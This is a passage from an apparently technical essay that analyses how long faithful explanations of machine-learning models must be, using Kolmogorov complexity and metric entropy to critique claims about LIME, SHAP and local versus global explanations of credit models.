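The first term is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts, and it is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The proof describes $y$ in two parts. The first part is the explanation, from which the interpreter can compute the probability of every possible output. The second part is a code of about $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$ bits that identifies $y$, using a standard coding method that gives likely outputs short codes. The term with the logarithm counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. Together the two parts form a program that outputs $y$, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program.

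Suzuki and Wang average over the inputs and correct outputs that occur in practice to derive what they call a quadrilemma. If correct outputs are complex given their inputs and the model predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. In their clearest illustration, the correct answer is always the same long random string. A model that reliably produces the string must contain it, and so must any complete explanation of the model.

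Suzuki and Wang also show why we can't measure the difficulty of the task by the complexity of the true probabilities themselves. We can make those probabilities as complex as we like by moving a tiny amount of probability to an output that is hard to describe. A model with a short explanation can leave out this change and still predict almost perfectly. The example of the lender with one rejected sequence shows that Rao's gap theorem has the same weakness, since a detail that hardly matters can account for nearly all of the complexity.

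Their inequality avoids this problem, but its lower bound on the explanation of a single input is never much larger than the output $y$ itself. This is because a program can simply print $y$, so the shortest program for $y$ is never much longer than $y$. Suppose a correct reply takes 10,000 bits to describe and the model gives it a probability of $2^{-2000}$. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs at least about 7,970 bits, or some 1,140 characters of plain English text, which anyone who can read the reply can also read. Most uses of LIME and SHAP explain decisions like a yes/no on a loan, where $K(y\mid x)$ is at most one bit plus a constant, so the inequality barely constrains the explanation.

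A single explanation that covers all inputs is subject to a stricter bound, because we can apply the same argument to a large batch of questions and answers at once. The bound then grows with how much of the answers the model can predict but a short program cannot. Nobody knows how much that is for human language. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it is large, noting that text generation worked poorly before large models arrived, but they accept that no calculation could confirm it.

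Suzuki and Wang's theorem also covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave to future work how short an explanation can be if it may be slightly wrong. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete, which is reasonable advice for large generative models. They also conclude that the theorem justifies methods such as LIME and SHAP, which were never meant to be complete. This overstates the case for LIME and SHAP, because the theorem shows that every short explanation leaves something out, not that these two leave out the right things.

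The argument assumes that the interpreter is the same for every model, works from the explanation, and cannot run the model. If it could run the model, an empty explanation would be completely faithful, because the interpreter could get every probability from the model directly. The inequality would then fail for any model that predicts complex outputs well. Rao's gap theorem also depends on the explanation standing alone, since a program that may call $f$ can reproduce $f$ in one line, however large $K(f)$ is.

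## How long an explanation of a smooth model must be

A random function is hard to explain because its outputs on neighbouring inputs are unrelated. Many models are smoother, so a slightly higher income, for example, barely changes the score. This smoothness allows an explanation to cover many inputs with one number, and we can calculate how many numbers it needs.

Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible inputs fill a cube with $d$ dimensions. The model $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

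$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,\max_i |x_i-y_i|.$$

With $L = 1$, moving every feature by up to a tenth of its range changes the output by at most 0.1. The constant is an upper limit, so a function that satisfies the condition with $L = 1$ also satisfies it with $L = 5$. Neural networks with bounded weights and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz. Decision trees and forests generally are not, because their output jumps at the thresholds.

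### Storing the model on a grid

Cut each side of the cube into $m$ equal parts, which gives $m^d$ cells, and store the model's output at the centre of each cell. To answer for an input $x$, the explanation looks up the cell that contains $x$ and returns the stored number. Every point in a cell is within $1/(2m)$ of the centre on each feature, so the answer is off by at most $L/(2m)$. To keep the error down to $\delta$ we need $m = L/(2\delta)$, rounded up, and the number of cells is about

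$$\left(\frac{L}{2\delta}\right)^d.$$

For a credit model with ten features, $L = 1$, an output between 0 and 1 and an allowed error of 0.05, $m$ is 10 and there are $10^{10}$ cells. Eight bits per cell distinguish 256 levels of output, and rounding to these levels adds about 0.002 to the error. The table therefore takes $8\times 10^{10}$ bits, or ten gigabytes, plus a short lookup program. It is accurate to within 0.052 on every input in the cube, including the hybrids that LIME and SHAP create. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, a person would need 20 years to read it, or 200 years if the model had an eleventh feature.

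Rao uses the same construction but measures closeness by Euclidean distance. The corner of a cell is then $\sqrt{d}/(2m)$ from the centre, so each side needs $L\sqrt{d}/(2\delta)$ parts. In the credit example, that is 32 parts per side and about $10^{15}$ cells. The table is larger because $L = 1$ is a weaker condition in Euclidean distance, allowing a function to change $\sqrt{10}$ times as fast when all ten features move together.

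Rao's bound on the length is of order $(L/\delta)^d \log(L/\delta)$, but the logarithm, which stands for the bits per cell, is unnecessary. The centres of neighbouring cells are $1/m$ apart, so their outputs differ by at most $L/m \le 2\delta$. We can go through the cells in an order that always moves to a neighbour, storing the first output in full and then only the changes. If the rounding step is a fixed fraction of $\delta$, each change takes a fixed number of bits however small $\delta$ gets. In the credit example, there are 53 possible changes at the same rounding, so six bits per cell are enough instead of eight.

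### Why no other format does much better

The grid is a crude format, but for some smooth functions no other format is far shorter. Lanthaler (2024) proves this in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* with a counting argument that works for any measure of distance and is easy to apply to the numbers in the credit example.

A grid with ten points along each side of the cube, at 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1, has $10^{10}$ points, each at least 1/9 from all the others. We can build a function by starting with the constant function 1/2 and adding either a small peak or a small dip at each point. Each peak or dip is 1/18 (about 0.056) high or deep and slopes back to 1/2 at a rate of 1, so neighbouring ones don't overlap. Every combination of peaks and dips gives a function with $L = 1$, and there are $2^{10^{10}}$ combinations.

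Any two of these functions differ by at least 1/9 (about 0.111) at one or more of the points. No single explanation can be within 0.052 of both, since the two would then differ by at most 0.104. So each function needs its own explanation. But there are fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ programs shorter than $10^{10}$ bits, so at least one function has no explanation that short. Fewer than one in a million of the functions have an explanation more than 20 bits shorter than $10^{10}$ bits. At six or eight bits per cell, the grid's length is within a factor of eight of the best possible for this class.

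The quantity behind this argument is called metric entropy. For a class of functions and an error $\varepsilon$, it is the logarithm (to base 2) of the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. Any format that can describe every member to within $\varepsilon$ needs at least this many bits. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov developed the theory in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959). Clements, in *Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions* (1963), quotes the result that the metric entropy of Lipschitz functions of $d$ features with a fixed Lipschitz constant grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^d$, with no logarithmic factor.

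Clements proved that the order stays the same if we average the error over the cube instead of taking the worst case. The proof uses a large set of functions, chosen from a family much like the peaks and dips, that differ from one another at many points. However, the order leaves out a factor that depends on $d$, which is large for ten features. A ten-dimensional peak has nearly all its volume near its base, so the functions above stay within 0.005 of 1/2 on average. The explanation "always 1/2" misses every peak and dip, yet its average error is a tenth of what we allowed. The figure of $10^{10}$ bits therefore holds only for worst-case error.

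Average error can also grow more slowly with the number of features. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) approximates Lipschitz functions by polynomials of low degree, for a family of input distributions that includes the bell curve. If the features are independent standard bell curves, a degree of about $(L/\delta)^2$ gives a root-mean-square error of $\delta$ for any number of features. A polynomial of fixed degree $r$ has on the order of $d^r$ coefficients, so doubling the number of features multiplies the length by about $2^r$, while it squares the number of cells in a grid. (With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the degree is 400, so nobody would call the polynomial short.)

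### A bound for the class is not a bound for each model

The counting argument proves that some functions with ten features and $L = 1$ need $10^{10}$ bits, but it does not identify one or give a lower bound for any particular model. Lanthaler gives the extreme case of a class with a single member, which has a metric entropy of zero because a decoder that always returns that member makes no error.

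Rao states a lower bound without this restriction, in which the worst-case error is at least on the order of $L\cdot 2^{-k/d}$ for every Lipschitz function $f$ and every explanation of at most $k$ bits. The model that always outputs 1/2 is a counterexample. It is Lipschitz with any constant, and the explanation "always 1/2" takes a few bits and has no error. Requiring the function to actually change at the rate $L$ does not fix the bound, because the model that returns its first feature does so with $L = 1$ and also has a perfect explanation of a few bits.

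Rao's proof has two errors. First, it assumes that a program of $k$ bits can divide the cube into at most $2^{k+1}$ regions with a constant output in each, but $2^{k+1}$ bounds the number of programs of that length, not the number of values one program can output. For example, a program that returns the first feature is a few characters long and outputs every value from 0 to 1. Second, after concluding that one region must be large, the proof assumes that $f$ must vary across it by about $L$ times its width. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is only an upper bound on how fast $f$ varies, so $f$ could be constant across the region.

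The correct statement concerns the hardest functions in the class. If about $(L/\delta)^d$ bits are necessary for an error of $\delta$, then with $k$ bits the error for those functions is of order

$$L\cdot k^{-1/d}.$$

Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning*, prove that $1/d$ is also the best exponent for root-mean-square error over the class. Rao's formula is too broad because it covers every function, and the error it gives for the hardest functions is far too small. With ten features, $L = 1$ and 1,000 bits, it gives a negligible error of about $2^{-100}$.

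The true figure in that case is 1/2. A cube with ten dimensions has 1,024 corners. A function can take the value 0 or 1 at each corner and slope to 1/2 in between with $L = 1$, because the corners are a distance of 1 apart. These functions are the truth tables of ten yes/no features with the gaps filled in smoothly. Any two of them differ by 1 at some corner, so no program can be within less than 1/2 of both everywhere. There are $2^{1024}$ such functions but fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits. So for nearly all of these functions, every explanation of up to 1,000 bits is off by at least 1/2 somewhere, which is no better than always answering 1/2.

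Rao also derives a lower bound for linear surrogates, the kind that LIME and SHAP fit. Under this bound, a linear surrogate with $n$ features has an error of at least the order of $L\sqrt{d}\,n^{-1/d}$ when it explains any Lipschitz model. The bound fails whenever the model is linear, as with the ten-coefficient model of the previous section, which a list of its coefficients reproduces exactly. The derivation treats the length of the grid as a lower bound on the length an explanation needs, when it is an upper bound.

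Rao's remarks on financial rules such as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, contain the same confusion. Rao cites the grid theorem to argue that accurate explanations of credit models must grow exponentially with the number of features, but the theorem proves only that explanations need not be longer than the grid. A scorecard that adds up 100 weighted features can be explained in about 1,000 bits if three decimals per weight are enough, while a grid with ten parts per side would have $10^{100}$ cells.

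Grohs and colleagues prove something close to the claim that such models are exceptions and a typical smooth function is hard. They construct a probability distribution over the class such that, for any coding scheme fixed in advance, the functions whose error falls faster than $k^{-1/d}$ have probability zero. This is much stronger than the existence of one hard function. But their distribution also gives probability zero to any countable set of functions. The models that a computer could ever run form such a set, because programs can be listed in order of length, so the result about "almost every function" need not apply to any model that someone might want to explain.

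### The model's own length as a ceiling

Since a model is a perfect explanation of itself, no explanation needs more than $K(f)$ bits, which is often far fewer than the grid takes. A neural network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each can be described completely in 32,000 bits, plus its architecture and the code that runs it. With the error of the credit example and eight bits per cell, the grid takes 80 bits for one feature and ten times as many for each feature added. It is shorter than the list of weights at three features (8,000 bits) but longer at four (80,000 bits). At ten features it takes 80 billion bits, 2.5 million times as many as the weights, and is less accurate. That is also more than the 56 billion bits of the language model with 7 billion parameters.

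A model can therefore be among the hardest in its class to explain only if it is enormous. A network with 32-bit weights must have roughly 300 million weights or more to need an explanation of $10^{10}$ bits. A small network with many features may still be impossible for a person to follow, even though it has an accurate description that is not astronomically long.

The ceiling also makes another of Rao's theorems trivial for any model with a finite program. According to the theorem, beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. Rao reads this as a law of diminishing returns that favours short explanations. But once the explanation may be as long as $K(f)$, the error is zero and no further bit can reduce it, so the theorem holds for any such model and implies nothing about explanations short enough to read.

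### Data that fill only a small part of the cube

Real data rarely spread over the whole cube. Taller people tend to weigh more, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Rao accounts for this with the box-counting dimension, which measures how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. Halving the side of the boxes doubles their number for a curve and quadruples it for a surface, so their dimensions are 1 and 2, even in a space with 1,000 dimensions.

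An explanation that only has to be accurate on the data can store the cells that contain data and ignore the rest. If the data have box-counting dimension $d_B$, Rao shows that a length of order $(1/\delta)^{d_B}\log(1/\delta)$ is enough for an expected error of $\delta$. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 features lie close to a surface of dimension 10, and the exponent drops from 1,000 to 10. (Rao says that the model may be assumed Lipschitz without loss of generality. It can't be, since a smooth approximation to a model with jumps may need a larger $L$ each time we reduce the error.)

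An explanation that covers only the surface is much shorter, but still long. With ten parts per side, the number of occupied cells falls from $10^{1000}$ to roughly $10^{10}$, depending on the surface's size and shape. The explanation must also record which cells these are, and identifying one cell out of $10^{1000}$ takes about 3,300 bits unless the surface has a simple description. For the hardest functions, the exponent can't go below 10 if the explanation must be accurate at every point of the surface. This is because Lanthaler's counting argument needs only enough inputs that are far enough apart, and a ten-dimensional surface has on the order of $(1/\delta)^{10}$ of them.

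A more serious problem for LIME and KernelSHAP is that they query the model on inputs off the data. Rao's result limits the expected error over the data distribution, so the explanation may return anything in cells without data. In the earlier example, the data are (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability and the model is $f(x) = x_1$. The explanation $g(x) = x_2$ agrees with $f$ on all the data, so its expected error is zero, but on the hybrid (1, 0), $f$ outputs 1 and $g$ outputs 0. At the input (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives the attributions (1/2, 0) for $f$ and (0, 1/2) for $g$, so a surrogate that is perfect by Rao's measure can credit the wrong feature entirely.

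If we also require accuracy on the hybrids, we lose most of the reduction in the number of cells. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to split 1,000 features between two data points, and for each split any of the $10^{10}$ occupied cells can combine with any other. The grid may then need up to $2^{1000}\times 10^{20}$ cells, or about $10^{321}$. Tabular LIME draws every feature separately, so its samples can land anywhere in the cube, and a guarantee that covers all of them brings back the exponent of 1,000.

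## Explanations that may call the model they explain

An explanation of one prediction doesn't have to cover the whole cube, only the inputs near the one it explains. That should make it shorter, and Rao has a theorem about how much shorter. Let $f$ be Lipschitz with constant $L$, and take a ball of radius $r$ around the input $x_0$, meaning all inputs within a distance $r$ of it. According to the theorem, an explanation that stays within $\delta$ of $f$ throughout the ball needs a length of order

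$$\log\frac{Lr}{\delta}.$$

In the credit example, with ten features, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a ball of radius 0.1 gives $\log_2 2 = 1$. The theorem ignores constant factors, so the actual length need not be one bit. Over the whole cube, some models need $10^{10}$ bits. Rao concludes that local explanations grow only logarithmically while global ones grow exponentially with the number of features, and that this justifies the greater tractability of LIME and SHAP.

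Most of that contrast arises because the proof changes its rules partway through and allows only the local explanation to call the model.

### Measuring length when the model comes free

Li and Vitányi (2008), in the standard textbook *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, set out to measure the "information that by itself describes the object completely". The stand-alone length $K(g)$ is such a measure, because the program for $g$ receives no other object as input. Li and Vitányi also define the conditional complexity that appeared in Suzuki and Wang's inequality, where the program for $x$ receives a second object $y$ as input. If $x$ and $y$ are the same, the program only has to copy its input. The program can ignore $y$ when it is unrelated to $x$, so having $y$ never makes the description longer by more than a constant, which Li and Vitányi put at 2 bits for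 one choice of machine.

With a black-box model, what comes free is the chance to ask questions. Computability theorists call a source of free answers an oracle, and Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective*, describe the version of Kolmogorov complexity that goes with it. Applied to explanations, it gives the model-relative description length $K^f(g)$: the number of bits in the shortest program that computes $g(x)$ for every input $x$ when it may call $f$ as a subroutine. Calls cost nothing, and the program may make as many as it likes. Since it may also make none,

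$$K^f(g) \le K(g) + c$$

for some constant $c$.

If the model's outputs are real numbers, a call also has to specify how many digits to return, but this adds little to the length of the explanation. *Algorithmic information, plane Kakeya sets, and conditional dimension* (2015) compares two ways to describe a point $x$ in space to $n$ bits of precision. One description can query an oracle for another point $y$, and the other receives $y$ to $n$ bits as input that doesn't count toward its length. The description with the oracle is longer by at most the number of bits needed to write down $n$, plus a constant.

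A model's source code can contain information that calling the model doesn't reveal. Suppose a programmer has left a random 1,000-bit password in a comment in the code. Someone with the code can print the password with a very short program, but no number of calls to $f$ will reveal it, because the comment has no effect on the outputs. $K^f$ describes the situation of an auditor who can only query the model, while a developer with the source code may be able to write still shorter programs.

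### Where the proof gets its constants

Rao's definition of local error covers every $g$ with $K(g)$ up to some limit $k$, so the theorem is supposed to be about explanations that stand alone. The proof starts with a ball of radius $r$ small enough that $Lr \le \delta$. Within it, the output differs from $f(x_0)$ by at most $Lr$, so an explanation that stores one number, $f(x_0)$, and always returns it has an error of at most $\delta$.

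This is correct, although the length does not match the theorem. The formula $\log(Lr/\delta)$ is zero when $Lr = \delta$ and negative for smaller balls, but storing an output between 0 and 1 to precision $\delta$ takes about $\log(1/\delta)$ bits however small the ball is. This is easy to fix by adding a term.

Rao divides larger balls into on the order of $(Lr/\delta)^d$ smaller ones of radius $\delta/L$, so that one constant is enough in each. Rao argues that the explanation need not list these regions or their values. It can instead be a program that takes an input $x$, works out which small region contains it, and "returns the appropriate constant approximation for that subregion". Rao adds the bits needed to write down $r$, $\delta$ and $L$ to a fixed amount for the algorithm, and gets a program length of $\log(Lr/\delta)$.

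Those bits contain no information about the model's outputs. Suppose one lender uses the model $f$ and another uses $1-f$, so that each favours the applicants the other turns away. Both models have the same Lipschitz constant, so with the same $r$ and $\delta$, Rao's recipe produces the same program for both. If that program did not call the model, it would return the same constants for both. But if $f$ gives an applicant 0.9, $1-f$ gives the same applicant 0.1, and no constant is within 0.05 of both.

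The program can get the right constant only from the model. If the program may call $f$ at the centre of each small region, the argument works but bounds $K^f$, not the $K$ in Rao's definition.

As a statement about $K$, the theorem is false. We can see this by making the ball bigger. If we measure distance by the largest change in any feature, as in the grid example, a ball of radius 1/2 around the centre of the cube is the entire cube. The theorem would then explain every Lipschitz model everywhere, to within $\delta$, in about $\log(L/2\delta)$ bits. But for nearly all the functions built from peaks and dips in the previous section, an explanation that accurate takes about $10^{10}$ bits. (Rao uses Euclidean distance, for which the radius has to be $\sqrt{d}/2$, but the contradiction is the same.)

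There seems to be no published correction or discussion of this proof. Later writing on Rao's paper has focused on the gap theorem. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) and Karakaya and Ercetin both cite the paper for that result. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article for people who certify AI systems, covers the gap theorem and the regulatory claim but not the local theorem. The objection above is therefore based only on the proof itself, and the example of $f$ and $1-f$ is the quickest way to check it.

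### Calling the model works just as well everywhere

The exponential gap between local and global explanations disappears when both may call the model $f$. To explain the credit model on the whole cube, a program can store the number of cells per side (10), move each feature to the centre of its cell, call $f$ there and return the answer. This program is accurate to within 0.05 on every input, and its length is of order $\log(L/\delta)$. The local version, for a ball of radius $r$, has length $\log(Lr/\delta)$, which for a radius of 0.1 is shorter by $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits.

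Moving the input to the centre of its cell is also pointless. A program that returns `f(x)` is shorter, and it is exactly right on every input. It works for any model, smooth or not, and it has the same few characters each time. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff note that if we treat the oracle as an extra input, the unavoidable constants do not depend on which oracle it is. There is therefore one constant $c$ such that

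$$K^f(f) \le c \quad\text{for every model } f.$$

The AND function, the ten-coefficient model and a random function of 100 features are all equally easy to explain by this measure. Rao's $\kappa_f(\delta)$ was meant to measure how many bits a model needs for a given accuracy, but under $K^f$ every model needs only a few, so $K^f$ on its own cannot rank models by how hard they are to explain. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly warns that a "tautological" explanation can be perfectly faithful and still provide no tangible information.

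Limiting calls can make the measure useful again only if the limit applies to the total number of different inputs on which the program ever calls $f$, across all possible questions. A limit on calls per answer doesn't help, since `f(x)` makes only one. If the total is zero, $K^f$ equals $K$.

### What a local explanation costs without the model

A program that stands alone has to store its constants. With distance measured by the largest change in any feature, a ball of radius $r$ is a small cube with sides of length $2r$. Each cell can be $2\delta/L$ wide, so there are

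$$\left(\frac{Lr}{\delta}\right)^d$$

cells, with $Lr/\delta$ rounded up to a whole number. The table shows this for the credit example, with the ball at the centre of the cube and eight bits per cell, as before.

| Radius | Cells | Bits stored | Rao's $\log_2(Lr/\delta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 million | 8.4 million | 2 |
| 0.5 (whole cube) | 10 billion | 80 billion | 3.3 |

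At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, the 8,192 bits for a radius of 0.1 would take about a minute to read, compared with 20 years for the whole cube. The reading time is shorter only because the explanation covers less space. A ball of this radius fills about a ten-millionth of the cube, and doubling the radius would increase the reading time to 18 hours.

The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of features. With 100 features and a radius of 0.1, there are $2^{100}$ cells, or about $10^{30}$. This is far fewer than the $10^{100}$ cells of the whole cube, but too many to store. Only a ball with $Lr \le \delta$ avoids this exponential growth, but the model's output barely changes there, so there is little to explain.

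No format can do much better than the stored table for every smooth model, by the same counting argument as in the previous section. The ball of radius 0.1 has 1,024 corners, each at least 0.2 from the others, so we can put a peak or a dip of 0.1 at each. This gives $2^{1024}$ functions with $L = 1$, and describing nearly any of them with an error below 0.1 takes about 1,024 bits or more. The stored table is within a factor of eight of that size.

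Like the bound for the whole cube, this bound applies only to the hardest functions in the class. The coefficients are enough to explain a model that is linear near $x_0$, whatever the radius.

A stronger assumption than Rao's gives a better route to short local explanations. Suppose the model curves only slightly, so that when every feature moves by at most $t$, the slope of the output along the way changes by at most $8t$. By calculus, the linear approximation at $x_0$ is then within $4r^2$ of the model throughout the ball of radius $r$, or within 0.04 when $r = 0.1$. The explanation consists of the output at $x_0$ and ten slopes. At eight bits each, that is 88 bits instead of 8,192 for a reader who already knows $x_0$, and rounding adds less than 0.01 to the error. With 100 features, 12 bits per number are enough, for a total of about 1,200 bits.

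So under this assumption, the length grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially. The Lipschitz condition alone doesn't imply this assumption, because a Lipschitz function may have sharp corners, as the peaks and dips do. Many neural networks also have such corners because they use ReLU, the most common activation function, which has a kink at zero.

### Local error is never worse than the global worst case

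Rao also proves a lemma that holds whether or not explanations may call the model, as long as the same rule applies to local and global explanations. For explanations of at most $k$ bits, let the local error at $x_0$ be the smallest achievable worst-case error on the ball around $x_0$. The lemma states that the average local error over all $x_0$ is at most $\varepsilon_f(k)$, the smallest achievable worst-case error over all inputs. The proof uses the best global explanation as the local explanation at every $x_0$. Its largest error on the ball can't exceed its largest error over all inputs, so the bound holds at each $x_0$ and the average is unnecessary.

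A small global error does not guarantee small local errors if the global error is an average over inputs. For the lender who rejects a single sequence of 1,000 answers, the explanation "approve everyone" has an expected error of $2^{-1000}$. Suppose an applicant's neighbourhood contains everyone who differs from them on at most 500 answers. About half of all applicants then have the rejected sequence in their neighbourhood, and for nearly all of these, any explanation of a few bits gets at least one neighbour wrong. The average local error is therefore about 1/2.

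Even in the worst-case setting, the lemma doesn't guarantee that restricting a surrogate to a neighbourhood reduces its error. The size of any reduction can depend on a small change in the neighbourhood, as the parity function shows. Suppose parity outputs 0 on an input, and the neighbourhood contains only the inputs that differ from it in at most one feature. Flipping any one feature changes the output to 1, so the linear surrogate "the number of flipped features" is exactly right. But over all inputs, every linear surrogate has a largest error of at least 1/2.

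If the neighbourhood also includes inputs with two flips, the advantage disappears. For any linear surrogate, the outputs on the two inputs that flip only feature 1 or only feature 2 add up to the same total as the outputs on the original input and the input that flips both. For parity, these totals are 2 and 0. The surrogate's errors on the four inputs must therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

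The lemma compares errors at equal length, so it doesn't imply that local explanations are easier to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) found cases where they are harder. It studies explanations that give a set of features sufficient to preserve the model's predictions, with no superfluous features. When the features come from an empirical distribution, meaning a finite dataset, finding such a set for the whole model can take only polynomial time, even for a neural network. Finding one for a single prediction is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

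### Converting one length into the other

A bound on $K^f$ does tell us something about $K$ once we add the cost of doing without the model. One way to do this is to attach the model to the explanation. We take the program that calls $f$, add the shortest program for $f$, and direct every call to it. Up to small terms, this gives

$$K(g) \le K^f(g) + K(f).$$

A trained model can be attached to an explanation that calls it because the model is itself a program. In computability theory, an oracle may answer questions that no program can, such as whether a given program ever stops, and in that case there would be no program to attach.

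The small terms arise because the combined program must encode where one part ends and the other begins. In general, this requires up to about twice the logarithm of the shorter part's length, or about 13 bits for a 100-bit explanation. Li and Vitányi warn against the "seductive" argument that joining two programs adds only a constant number of bits.

We can also leave the model out and store its answers. Let $B$ be the total number of bits in all the different answers that the program ever gets from $f$, over all the inputs it has to handle. Then, again up to small terms,

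$$K(g) \le K^f(g) + B.$$

The stand-alone program contains the original program and a list of these answers. It doesn't need a list of the questions, because it can work them out by running the original program on every input in a fixed order. Each time the original program makes a new call, the stand-alone program supplies the next answer from the list. This could take an astronomically long time, but running time doesn't affect $K$.

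Which method gives the better bound depends on the region and the model. Attaching the previous section's neural network with 1,000 weights takes about 32,000 bits. Storing the answers for the whole cube takes far more, but storing them for a ball of radius 0.1 takes fewer bits, 8,192.

Both are upper limits, and the true length may be much shorter. For example, LIME might use 5,000 model outputs of 32 bits each, a total of 160,000 bits, to produce ten weights that take up 320 bits, and the outputs are no longer needed once the weights are computed.

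To see how much access to the model actually saves, we can use the chain rule, which the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) prove for strings of bits. Up to logarithmic terms, describing two objects together takes as many bits as describing one of them and then the other with the first one free. We can start with either the model or the explanation, and the total is the same:

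$$K(f) + K(g \mid f) \approx K(g) + K(f \mid g).$$

Here $K(g \mid f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $g$ that receives $f$'s table of outputs as free input. If the number of inputs is finite, this is nearly the same as $K^f(g)$, because a program can build the table by calling $f$ on every input. Rearranging gives

$$K(g) - K^f(g) \approx K(f) - K(f \mid g).$$

The left side is the number of bits the explanation saves by calling the model, and the right side is the number of bits by which the written-out explanation would shorten a description of the model. The handbook chapter *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls this common quantity the algorithmic mutual information of the explanation and the model.

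The ten-coefficient model, which takes 33,000 bits, makes the equation easy to check. If the explanation is the same model with its coefficients rounded to three decimals, it takes about 100 bits plus a short fixed program when it can't call the model. When it can, it gets each coefficient by setting one feature to 1 and the rest to 0, so it doesn't have to store them and is about 100 bits shorter. Someone who has the rounded coefficients needs only the remaining 997 digits of each to recover the full model, which is about 100 bits less than describing it from scratch.

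The explanation "Approve everyone" gets no shorter by calling the model and reveals nothing about it. The program `f(x)` is shorter by all $K(f)$ bits because it calls the model instead of including it. Written out in full, the program would reveal the whole model, but a reader who receives only `f(x)` gets none of those bits. The more an explanation is shortened by calling the model, the more information is therefore missing for a reader who can't call it.

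### LIME and SHAP deliver numbers

Rao's theorem would not justify LIME or SHAP even if we accepted it as a theorem about $K^f$. The explanation in the proof is a program that calls the model each time someone uses it. LIME and KernelSHAP call the model while computing an explanation, but they return a fixed list of coefficients that must be used without further calls to the model.

The correct stand-alone bound counts against LIME and SHAP as methods for describing a model on a ball. Ten weights and an intercept at 32 bits each take 352 bits. For nearly all the functions with a peak or a dip at each of the 1,024 corners, no explanation of that length has a worst-case error below 0.1 on the ball. The explanation "always 1/2" already achieves an error of 0.1. So there are smooth models for which the best list of LIME weights is no more accurate near $x_0$ than a constant.

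LIME and SHAP fit their surrogates to masked inputs, in which missing features are replaced by their baseline values, rather than to points throughout a ball around $x_0$. Suppose every feature of an applicant differs from its baseline by more than 0.1. Then every masked input except $x_0$ itself lies outside the ball of radius 0.1. The SHAP surrogate is exact at $x_0$, but the fit contains no information about any other point in the ball. The surrogate isn't even defined for an applicant whose income is 3% higher, because the mask can only keep the income or replace it with the baseline.

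Tabular LIME, which sorts values into bins, does give a value for that applicant, but it gives the same value for every input in the same bins. If the ball lies inside the bins of $x_0$, the surrogate is constant on the ball, as in the first step of Rao's proof. In the proof that constant is $f(x_0)$, but LIME's regression can produce a different one. For instance, the equal-weight surrogate for AND was off by 1/4 at the input it explained.

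Suzuki and Wang's classification fits this better. They put SHAP among the methods that report numbers about part of a model's behaviour, and LIME among those that build a surrogate and give up some performance for the sake of explanation. Neither description implies that an explanation is accurate throughout a ball.

Karakaya and Ercetin add that, for Rao's theory as a whole, a short, valid explanation may exist but be impossible to recover from the model's outputs on masked inputs.

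Rao's practical guidelines recommend local explanations for complex models with many features, and cite the local theorem in support. The advice may still be sensible, because a local explanation only has to describe the model in one region. But how much shorter it can be depends on the size of that region and how the model behaves there, and the theorem's logarithm does not measure either.

### Who can run an explanation that calls the model

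*Algorithmic information theory* describes Kolmogorov complexity as the length of a message to a receiver who has no prior knowledge that narrows down the possible messages. $K^f$ is then the length of a message to a receiver who already has access to the model. The right measure depends on who will read the explanation.

A developer has the model, so they can use a script that calls it as easily as any other explanation. A 100-line program that finds the nearest approved applicant, or reruns SHAP on request, can be very useful to a developer, although it would be useless without the model. But a developer would learn nothing from `f(x)`, even though it is short and accurate, so an explanation for a reader with access to the model also has to save that reader some work.

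An applicant who has been refused a loan usually can't run the lender's model. The explanation "Your score is whatever the model returns for the nearest cell centre" would be accurate to within 0.05 but give the applicant no useful information. The applicant needs a $K(g)$-bit explanation with the model's answers written out. For the ball of radius 0.1 in the credit example, this could be a table of 1,024 numbers, which would fit on a page or two. For a model whose slopes change slowly, it could be the current score and ten slopes, from which the applicant could estimate the effect of paying off some debt.

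The fixed interpreter in Suzuki and Wang's definition of complete faithfulness also works without the model. They include the interpreter because the explanations could otherwise be meaningless labels, one for each model. A serial number, for example, identifies a model uniquely, but only someone with a catalogue of all models could use it to look up every prediction.

An auditor who can query the model but not see its code can run an explanation that calls the model for as long as the lender keeps the connection open. But if the lender has replaced the model since the disputed decision, the explanation will describe the new model without any sign of the change. A written table would still describe the old model, so it is better evidence for a complaint about a past decision, provided that it was accurate when the lender issued it.

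Query access also lets the auditor test explanations that stand alone. If 300 inputs drawn at random from the ball show no error above 0.05, the auditor can be 95% confident that larger errors occur on less than 1% of the ball. The test would almost certainly miss a rare exception, such as the one rejected sequence of answers. The applicant holding the same table cannot check it and has to trust the lender or the auditor.

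## How many model queries an attribution needs

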